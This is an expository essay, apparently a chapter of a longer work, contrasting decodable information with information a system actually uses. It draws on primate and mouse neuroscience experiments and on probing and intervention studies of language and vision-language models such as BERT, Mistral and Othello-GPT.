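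In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher had people judge the category of objects shown so briefly that people sometimes made mistakes. Patterns of activity in the early visual areas, which contain a map of the visual field, carried information about the category. So did patterns in the lateral occipital complex, a region further along that responds to the shapes of objects. But only the patterns in the lateral occipital complex carried more of this information when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake.

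The result suggests that people's answers do not depend on the coarse pattern a scanner picks up in the early areas. The brain may still use what those areas carry about objects, since most of what the later region receives has come through them. The link between the later region's pattern and correct answers does not prove that people used that pattern. They may have paid more attention on some trials, which could have both sharpened the pattern and improved their answers without one causing the other.

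More recent work shows how widely decodable information can spread through the brain. *Neural mechanisms for the attention-mediated propagation of conceptual information* describes a task in which people saw a target picture and a distractor. A classifier could recover the category of either picture from the ventral visual cortex, the parietal lobes and even areas that control movement. Decoding the distractor's category from the motor cortex is hardly evidence that the motor cortex needs that information, though the distractor may have influenced people's responses in some way.

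Lee de-Wit and colleagues (2016) argued that information in Shannon's sense passes from a sender to a receiver, and that in a decoding study the receiver is the experimenter. To learn what information the brain has, researchers would need to treat some other part of the brain as the receiver. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticised what they called the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier will use any difference between the patterns that improves its accuracy, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain.

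As with 𝒱-information, a simple predictor's success does not show that anything in the brain is connected to do the same. Decoding is often defended on the grounds that most of these classifiers only add up their inputs with different weights, which a neuron can roughly do with the signals it receives. But no neuron receives the blood-oxygen signals that the classifier learned from. Ritchie and colleagues thought decoding could provide better evidence if researchers connected it to behaviour, for example by checking whether people are slowest to judge the patterns that are hardest to classify. Williams and colleagues made a similar connection to behaviour by comparing right and wrong answers, as did Pica and colleagues by measuring intersection information in rats.

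### Changing what a monkey sees

The middle temporal area, or MT, is a patch of visual cortex in which more than 90% of neurons each respond mainly to movement in one direction. Cells that respond mainly to the same direction lie together in columns. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) described experiments on whether monkeys use these cells to judge movement.

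Each monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the others appeared at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. The experimenters controlled the difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that moved together.

In one experiment, researchers recorded from a single MT cell while the monkey did the task. They then calculated how well an observer could judge the dots' direction by comparing the cell's response with that of an imaginary cell, identical except that it responded best to the opposite direction. The observer could be right 82% of the time when only 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. So, at least in this case, recording from one cell gave slightly better information about the dots than the monkey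 used with its whole brain.

After a toxin destroyed a few square millimetres of MT, the monkey needed three to eight times as high a percentage of the dots to move together before it could judge their direction. The damage affected only the part of the visual field that the destroyed tissue served, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before, so it was not just ill or distracted. But Newsome and colleagues pointed out that MT might merely supply some general stimulation to another area that detects the motion. Damaging MT would then impair the monkey's judgement even if MT did not detect motion itself.

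Electrical stimulation addressed this possibility. In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) used displays near the limit of what the monkeys could judge, so that a small influence could change the decision. On half the trials, they passed a tiny current of 10 microamps through an electrode in MT while the dots were visible. The monkeys became more likely to report movement in the direction that the cells around the electrode preferred. A general boost to some other area would not favour upward movement when the electrode was among "upward" cells and downward movement when it was among "downward" ones.

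Even in MT, though, the cells that carry the information do not all contribute equally. Many MT cells also respond to depth through disparity, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that only had to judge direction. In two of the monkeys, stimulation had large effects where the cells were insensitive to depth, and little or no effect where they were sensitive to it. Cells at both kinds of site carried information about direction, but these two monkeys apparently relied much more on the cells that were insensitive to depth.

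### A strong correlation with little effect

The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, receives signals from MT and helps to direct eye movements. While a monkey watches moving dots, many LIP cells gradually increase their firing if the monkey is going to look at the target they respond to, and the increase is faster when the movement is clearer. Many neuroscientists concluded that these cells add up the evidence for a decision, since cells that did so would be expected to fire in this way.

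Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this by comparing LIP with MT in two monkeys, in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They first measured how closely each cell's activity followed the monkey's choices, using a statistic called choice probability. This is the probability that a cell fires more on a trial where the monkey makes the choice the cell favours than on a trial with identical dots where the monkey makes the other choice. A value of 0.5 means the cell's activity has no connection with the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

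Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and checked with a row of electrodes that it had worked. With MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of movement fell by 68.5%. It recovered as soon as the dots moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells did not cover. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7% over 21 sessions, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the monkeys gave the same weight as before to early and late parts of the movement. Silencing LIP therefore had little or no effect on the monkeys' judgements, even though its activity was more closely related to the decision than MT's was.

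How strongly a cell's activity correlates with a decision need not reflect how much the cell contributes to it. In an election with a million voters, the votes decide the result, but any one vote barely correlates with it. The next day's headlines correlate with the result almost perfectly but have no effect on it. Similarly, an MT cell may be one of very many that contribute to the decision, while an LIP cell may receive signals about a decision already made in other areas. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* argues that, in two other areas, a cell's activity can correlate with choices because of feedback from later stages of processing rather than because the cell contributes to those choices.

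Silencing LIP did affect another task, in which the monkeys saw two targets flash and could look at either one. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose the target on the opposite side less often, by about nine percentage points on average, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The monkeys evidently use information in LIP for something, but an experimenter who had tested them only with the moving dots might have concluded that they don't.

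### What silencing an area can miss

The monkeys might have relied on another brain area while LIP was silenced, like the animal that reads its second cell only when the first stops firing. Katz and colleagues looked for signs that the monkeys got worse and then recovered, either within a session or from one session to the next, and found none. They also put both targets on the same side, so that the LIP in the other half of the brain would be less able to help, and silencing still made no clear difference. But they acknowledged that other areas might take over too quickly for them to notice, or might do the same job all along.

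*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* gives some reason to think that monkeys compensate when LIP is silenced. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two lights had come on first. Silencing LIP impaired their decisions, but the impairment faded on two time scales. If monkeys do compensate, an average over many trials and sessions will understate how much an animal normally relies on the area. The disagreement with Katz and colleagues is not settled. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes the earlier studies as divided, with some finding a bias towards one side and one finding no effect.

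Recovery can also follow permanent damage. The monkey with a small lesion in MT returned to its old performance within a week, with daily practice. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side and never fully recovered, but it improved after the first week, so some of this improvement must have come from pathways outside MT. A scientist who had tested this second monkey only a month later would have underestimated what MT does in a healthy monkey.

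The same caution applies to *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, which concerns judgements of number. Researchers had found cells in and around LIP that respond to how many things are in view, but silencing the region did not support the idea that it has a special role in telling numbers apart. This result counts against the region being irreplaceable for the task, but is compatible with it normally contributing alongside other regions.

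A positive result can mislead too, because silencing an area may do more than remove the information of interest. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, helps trigger eye movements, so if silencing it makes a monkey slower to report a decision, the reason could be that its eyes are slower to move. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* therefore compared this delay with the delay in a task that required an eye movement but no decision. When the dots gave the weakest evidence, decisions slowed by about five times as much as eye movements alone, and the size of the delay depended on the strength of the evidence. Slower eye movements would not explain this pattern, and the better explanation is that the monkeys now needed more evidence before deciding.

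Other experimenters had found that electrically stimulating LIP influenced both which way monkeys decided and how quickly. Katz and colleagues objected that a current can activate distant areas through the fibres that connect them to LIP, so the effect need not depend on the evidence that LIP cells carry. The two findings are also compatible, because stimulation can show that the rest of the brain can respond to a signal from LIP, and hence that the signal is usable, even if the monkey does not ordinarily need it.

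One of the more promising recent approaches uses silencing to sort out these ambiguous correlations. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments on four monkeys, two judging movement and two judging shape. The researchers recorded local field potentials, which are slow electrical signals from the tissue around an electrode that partly reflect input from elsewhere. They measured how well these signals predicted the monkeys' choices before and after silencing the local cells. A correlation that survives cannot depend on those cells firing, so it probably comes from another area, while one that disappears is a better candidate for a contribution to the choice. They concluded that signals from different sources show up at different frequencies. This does not yet identify what any particular cell contributes, but it lets researchers split an ambiguous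 correlation into two that they can test separately.

By contrast, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* relies on a large set of recordings, from 3,566 LIP neurons. The monkeys made one eye movement to signal that they had decided and a second to report their choice, so the researchers could separate activity related to the decision's timing from activity related to its content. This gives a much more precise description of what is present in LIP, but it would still take an intervention to find out which of that activity the monkeys need.

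### Telling a mouse that it is somewhere else

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Neuroscientists have long thought that together they form a kind of map. Most of the evidence for this was correlational until Robinson, Descamps and colleagues switched on chosen place cells in mice (*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, 2020).

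The mice ran along a two-metre virtual corridor with their heads held still under a microscope. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop for three seconds in the reward zone, a stretch of the corridor that looked unmarked, and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall. The mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

Robinson and colleagues had made the neurons glow when active and fire in response to light. They recorded about 600 neurons in each session, roughly 140 of them place cells, and picked out the place cells that fired in the reward zone. On later trials, they activated these cells for one second when the mouse reached the middle of the corridor, before the reward zone. The mice licked more there, as they normally would in the reward zone, even though on average only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Activating a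 larger number of cells that were not place cells did not increase licking, so the mice were not merely reacting to a burst of brain activity.

Activating the reward-zone cells might have signalled to the rest of the brain that the mouse was in the reward zone, or it might just have triggered licking. These cells normally fire while the mouse is licking, so the first experiment cannot distinguish between the two. In other sessions, the team activated cells that normally fire near the start of the corridor. The mice's average speed did not change noticeably at that point, but they later spent more time beyond the reward zone and overshot it more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells. They also sometimes stopped in the right place and failed to lick. If the stimulation had simply triggered running, the mice would have sped up at once. The effect further down the corridor is easier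 to explain if the stimulation misled them about how far they had come, much as stilts mislead an ant. The evidence comes from only seven mice, and the virtual walls showed them their true position throughout, so this reading is plausible but not certain.

The stimulation also had side effects. Other place cells became less active, and many later changed the places where they fired. The mice began to slow down before they reached the point of stimulation, as if they expected it, and after the sessions with reward-zone cells they licked less in the real reward zone. The light may also have activated some cells outside the plane that the microscope imaged. The basic result still holds, since activating other cells did not make mice lick early, but these side effects make it hard to say how much of the behaviour was due to the 15 cells.

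### Whether neurons carry a code

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the problem starts with his colleagues' language. When they find a correlation between neurons and a stimulus, they say that the neurons "encode" the stimulus, and then that the brain "decodes" it. *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) replies to commentators on an earlier article in which he criticised this metaphor, and its central question is "information for whom?"

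In one example, heart cells fire faster when an animal runs, so an observer could estimate its running speed from them. Schultz and Gava agreed that one should not say the heart encodes running speed, because that would not be a reasonable analysis of a code. Brette replied that they had not said what makes an analysis reasonable. The distinction between present and used information provides an answer. The firing carries information about speed, but its role is to drive the heart and supply the body with blood. As far as this example goes, nothing in the animal uses the firing to determine how fast the animal is moving. If a brain circuit did respond to the heartbeat in order to judge speed, the information would be used as well as present.

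De-Wit and colleagues, in their reply, granted that researchers too often study what an experimenter can decode, and proposed to study what the brain might be able to decode instead. Brette thought this proposal made the same mistake, because an experimenter who decodes neural activity gets a description of the stimulus, such as "upward movement", whereas the brain doesn't translate its activity into descriptions. Two other commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, objected, much as Ramsey had, that a code needs an interpreter who already understands it.

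The objection is sound against anyone who thinks that a later brain area reads MT as a scientist does, but the monkey results can be explained without such a reader. The circuits that receive signals from MT only have to move the eyes to one light when "upward" cells are more active and to the other when "downward" cells are. Millikan's consumers work this way too, since they only have to act appropriately, not to understand. De-Wit and colleagues' proposal holds if "decode" means only this, though "use" would then be a better word.

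Brette also objected to inferring codes from what a task seems to require. The psychologist Randy Gallistel had argued that an animal that steers by the sun must subtract the sun's compass direction from that of its goal, and that its brain must therefore encode both angles. Brette thought this projected an engineer's solution onto the animal. Webb's cricket robot supports this caution, because it solved a problem without the separate step that biologists had expected. The case for the ant's odometer is stronger than Gallistel's argument because it rests on an experiment rather than on how one would design an ant. When biologists changed the relation between steps and distance, the ants went wrong in the predicted direction.

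His last complaint applies to interventions as well as to decoding. He argued that claims of the form "the firing of neuron X causes behaviour B" are a poor way to understand a system whose parts all affect one another, and that even a set of gears has to be explained by how the whole is organised. Robinson and colleagues' results partly support him, because stimulating a few cells in their mice disturbed many others. The results don't show that 15 neurons contain the thought "the sugar is here". But even if the whole network produces the behaviour, the behaviour can still depend on which cells are active. In these mice it did, since activating cells for the reward zone made them lick too early, and activating cells for the start of the corridor made them go too far.

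## Information that can be decoded from neural networks but is not used

A neuroscientist who records from 600 cells in a mouse's brain misses millions of others, but a researcher studying an artificial neural network can read every internal state exactly and rerun the same input as often as she likes. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, each layer computing new lists from the previous ones. The numbers produced by a particular input are the network's activations. The weights, which determine how each layer calculates, stay fixed once training ends. In a moderately sized model, one token's activations at one layer may be a list of about 4,000 numbers.

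Nobody can tell by looking at a list of activations what information it carries, so researchers train probes. To look for information about parts of speech, they run the network on thousands of sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, and save the activations. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest-scoring one. Researchers test the probe on new sentences and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. As with brain scans, high accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that it is used.

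### Probes that do the work themselves

A powerful probe may also get its score partly by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy. But many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise its usual label.

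Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that "cat", for example, might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A larger probe did only slightly better on the real task but scored 92.8% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the larger probe's was 4.5, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about ELMo.

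*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If the activations reveal which word is present, and the label depends only on the word, then they also carry full information about the label in Shannon's sense. A control task therefore can't cleanly separate what is in the network from what is in the probe. Control tasks are still worth using because they show how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

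Researchers still use control tasks, choosing controls that test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurred. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and the real probes clearly beat this control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, interprets high selectivity as showing that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but the network may still not use that property.

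### Features that the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks, because it was the same in every example. Yet a probe could tell past from present in one such network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

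Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still similar whether or not tense could have helped the network with its task.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Apparently, training does little to remove unneeded information from a network with spare capacity.

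### Erasing a feature

Ravichander and colleagues knew what their networks needed because they had designed the task. For a model trained on ordinary text, one has to find out by intervening. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a feature and removed from the activations whatever the probe relied on. If the probe relies on a single direction *w*, the new activations are

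*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*,

so that *w* · *h*′ = 0 and the probe has nothing left to read. Another probe may still find the feature in a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until no new linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the commonest label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which chooses a word.

With the original word visible in the text, BERT reproduces it 94% of the time. Erasing part-of-speech information removed 264 directions and cut this to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from which directions were removed. A probe for whether a word ends a phrase was right 83% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that feature raised BERT's accuracy by about 0.3 points.

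Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across six grammatical features between how well a probe could decode a feature and how much BERT's performance fell when that feature was removed. Six features is a small sample, and the procedure removed much more from the activations for some features than for others. For one feature it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random does nearly as much damage. The phrase endings are better evidence, because they show that a feature can be easy to decode and make no difference to the next step.

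Information about phrase endings may still have affected BERT's predictions at earlier layers. In most of today's language models, as in BERT, each layer adds its result to what it received, so information can remain in the activations after the network has last used it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the original word and erased phrase endings at each layer in turn, BERT's predictions worsened most when the erasure was at the sixth of its twelve layers. However, their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes rebuilt a feature that it had erased.

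ELMo and BERT are small and old by current standards, and researchers now usually work with more precise tools. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against concluding that a network doesn't need some information just because removing one direction left its output unchanged. It recommends retraining the probe first, in case the information survives elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares probes with interventions in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. One probe scored 100% at all 32 layers, but the causal effect was concentrated around the fifth, so the probe's accuracy did not indicate where to intervene.

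Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a single successful probe, which uses the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some of the features that the probe relied on also affected the model's output, and removing these changed up to 27% of its answers. Removing an equal number of features that affected only the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe relied on both information that the model used and information that it did not, and Tiwari and colleagues could not distinguish the two using the probe's weights alone.

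### Language models that answer wrongly

It is more surprising when a model gives a wrong answer even though a probe can find the right one in its internal states. The model may be unable to use this information, just as a tree cannot use the climate record in its rings, or it may be able to use it but have failed to do so this time. Trying a different prompt can help distinguish these cases because it leaves the model itself unchanged. If the new wording produces the right answer, the model could already use the information. Retraining changes the model, so it may teach the model to use information that it could not use before.

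In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four language models on ten sets of questions. They trained probes on a model's activations at the words stating its answer to predict whether that answer was correct. On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 85% of the time. The best method based on the model's output probabilities did so 75% of the time.

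They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer. On questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, while the model's standard answer, built from the most likely word at each step, was right 11% of the time. On arithmetic problems of the same kind, the figures were 82% and 10%.

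These figures exaggerate the benefit because they cover only questions on which the model usually fails. Over all the trivia questions, the probe raised accuracy from 63% to 71%, while taking the most frequent of the 30 answers gave 67%. The probe did worse than this majority vote on questions that the model mostly got right. For the base version of Mistral, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, the probe did not improve overall accuracy on trivia. Probes trained on one kind of task also rarely did better on another kind than the model's own output probabilities, so they probably had not found a general signal of truth that the model left unused.

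Some of this information must be usable, since Mistral does better than chance when asked whether its own answer is correct. On trivia, its replies scored 74% at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 85% for the probe on the same measure. On arithmetic, its replies scored only 60%, compared with 92% for the probe. The model may be unable to use the rest of the information about its arithmetic, or this may have been the wrong way to ask.

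### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure such gaps. They pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and define a model's knowledge, relative to some method of scoring answers, as

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher *K* than any score based on its output probabilities. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. BMW makes an engine called B58. Ranking the candidate answers by these probabilities put the correct one first in 3 pairs out of 8. A linear probe of the model's internal states ranked all 8 pairs correctly.

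Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list themselves. This is less remarkable when there were few incorrect answers to rank. The question about the bus had only four, so a random ranking would put a given correct answer above all of them a fifth of the time.

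The probe cannot have learned these facts in its own training, because the researchers trained it on other questions. But they did train it to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the external scores involved no such training. A fairer comparison might be to train the model on the same examples to judge answers in words.

Even without such training, it helped to ask the model whether a candidate answer was correct. The probability that it would reply "True" was the best external score in every test, and for the bus it ranked 5 of the 8 pairs correctly. Much of what a model fails to produce is therefore usable in the ordinary sense, since the right question brings it out, just as people often recognise a name they could not recall. The information that only the probe could extract is harder to classify, because another prompt might extract some of it too. Gekhman and colleagues tried three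 external scores, but their definition requires the probe to beat all possible ones.

Recognising a correct answer is also of limited use to a system that never generates it. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32%.

### Vision-language models

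A vision-language model consists of a visual encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a language model, which receives those activations through a connecting layer and answers questions in words. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that the whole model often does much worse on visual tasks than its encoder does alone.

Fu and colleagues tested models on six visual tasks. In one, the model is shown a point marked in one picture and has to say which of four points in another picture corresponds to it. Fu and colleagues report that the full models often performed at chance, although their encoders' activations contained enough information to solve the tasks. The models' answers also resembled the ones they gave without an image. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that these layers do not degrade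 the visual information. To test whether the wording of the question was the problem, Fu and colleagues trained a short series of artificial "words" to put before it. This helped somewhat, but the full models still did worse than their encoders.

From experiments with fine-tuning, or further training, Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual activations. Retraining is easier to interpret here than it would be for trivia, because a language model that improves at trivia may just have learned more facts, but it cannot have learned the contents of a picture it has not yet seen. If a retrained language model does better on new images while the encoder stays the same, the encoder must already have been supplying the necessary information. The modest effect of the artificial words suggests, however, that the original model mostly could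 not have used that information on these tasks.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how common such failures are. They asked models about the colour, material or shape of objects, and used probes to check whether the activations contained both the object and the attribute. The activations contained both in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of those made by Alibaba's Qwen. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, the figures are at least 77.5% and 61%.

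"Unused" may be too strong a word for some of these errors, because information can influence an answer without deciding it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which Qwen was shown an image that contradicts expectations, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs, and gave the familiar number instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for a small version of the model, and 62.5% for a larger one, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above one half. In later layers, the familiar number became more probable. The later layers may not have used the true count, or they may have used it but an expectation from the language model's training outweighed it. One could test this by changing only the number of legs in the picture and checking whether the probability of the true answer changes, even if the model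 still gives the familiar one.

In at least some cases, models can use the neglected evidence without retraining. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. They used this attention to pick out the relevant region and masked the rest, which improved accuracy in four families of models, including LLaVA and Qwen. The masking was done by an outside procedure, somewhat like the scanner and pump that would let a tree use its rings. But the pump would also do the watering for the tree, whereas these models could already turn the highlighted evidence into an answer.

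Sometimes a model can use what it has learned about images only when it is given an image. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares visual and written versions of the same task, using models such as Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral that do better on the visual version. It finds that these models fail to use their visual representations on the written version, and that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can help. A model can therefore have information that it can use for one purpose but not for another, as with the cuckoo chick's information about eggs.

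### The last step before the answer

The closest parallel to growth rings is at the very end of a network. A language model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are" computes a score for each word from its final activations *h*, and chooses "are" if

(*w*_are − *w*_is) · *h* > 0,

where the *w*s are the weights for the two words. Anything in *h* that does not affect this product cannot affect the choice, however easily a probe could read it.

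*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows that models in the Pythia series contain information early in training that they cannot yet use. After 512 training steps, a probe classified subjects as singular or plural more accurately than the model chose the verb. The activations already separated the two cases, but along a direction that did not yet match the difference between the weights for the two verb forms in the model's last stage. In a smaller Pythia model after 1,000 steps, replacing only this last stage with the one from the end of training raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, though the gain depends on how the two sets of coordinates are aligned. The partly trained model's own last stage could not use this extra information to choose the verb until ordinary training made it usable.

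A more capable model can also give a wrong answer because it fails to use information that can be decoded from its internal states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to report one variable's value when the text also contains competing ones. On trials where the model named the wrong value, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times as often as chance. No later layer remained to correct the mistake. The same model, with the same weights, named the right value on about a quarter of all trials, so it could evidently use this kind of information but failed to on the other trials.

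## Interventions on what neural networks use

When a probe finds the correct value in a network that outputs the wrong one, it has found information the network did not use. To find out what a network does use, researchers change its activations mid-calculation. Elazar and colleagues did this by erasing a feature in BERT, but a drop in performance after erasure is hard to interpret because many kinds of damage can cause one. Replacing information with different information is a better test because researchers can predict which new output should follow. For the same reason, stimulating a monkey's area MT was more informative than destroying part of it.

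### How to replace a piece of information

Suppose we want to know whether a language model uses the number of the subject, singular or plural, when it continues "The man with the children". We first look for a state that might carry this information. One way is to run the model on many sentences with singular subjects and many with plural ones, and to average the activations at one layer for each group. Call the averages *m*_s and *m*_p. While the model processes our sentence, we then replace its activations *h* at that layer with

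*h*′ = *h* + α(*m*_p − *m*_s),

where α sets the size of the change. Another common method, activation patching, copies a state from one run of the network into another.

We should state our prediction before looking at the result. If the model uses the subject's number, it should now prefer "wave" to "waves", but still choose a verb that makes sense for a man with children. We also need two controls. A random change of the same size should not have this effect, and testing one shows how much of the result comes from merely disturbing the network. The original change should also make no difference where the sentence needs a past-tense verb such as "waved", which is the same in the singular and the plural.

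The weights stay the same throughout, so a sensible response to the new state shows that the network could already use that kind of information.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned this kind of experiment into a test for representation. She proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation could misrepresent the property. Many philosophers already accept these conditions, and Harding asked how to check them in a language model.

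The first criterion requires a probe *g* that predicts the property from the activations of new inputs. To test the second, one needs an intervention *a* that makes the probe less certain,

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)),

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. This has to hold for every successful probe that might plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads the activations. Probes for *other* properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, it was using the information.

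The intervention has to change the output in the expected way, not just make it worse. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing its information about the subject's number should make the two about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still has the number right, so we have damaged something else.

Harding illustrated the third criterion with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT's activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. She can test this by shifting the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other information unchanged. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word and this caused the error.

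No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore treats them as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar criteria for information and use but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a test for representation need not mention error. This is fair for a wrong state considered by itself. But Harding's test also considers what the rest of the network does with the wrong state, and together these can explain why the network gave one wrong answer rather than another.

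### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or any description of the board.

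The trained model's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A non-linear probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of the squares, while a similar probe on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. Linear probes were inaccurate at every layer, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The earlier linear probes had been trained to distinguish black from white, but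 the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the same black disc changes category with every move. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues stopped it partway through a game and adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the change at several layers. In one example, the next layer reversed the first edit, presumably because it still had access to information about earlier moves.

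Li and colleagues took the model's top *N* choices, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if it had kept playing by the original board. Each wrong choice counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong choice in every 17 cases.

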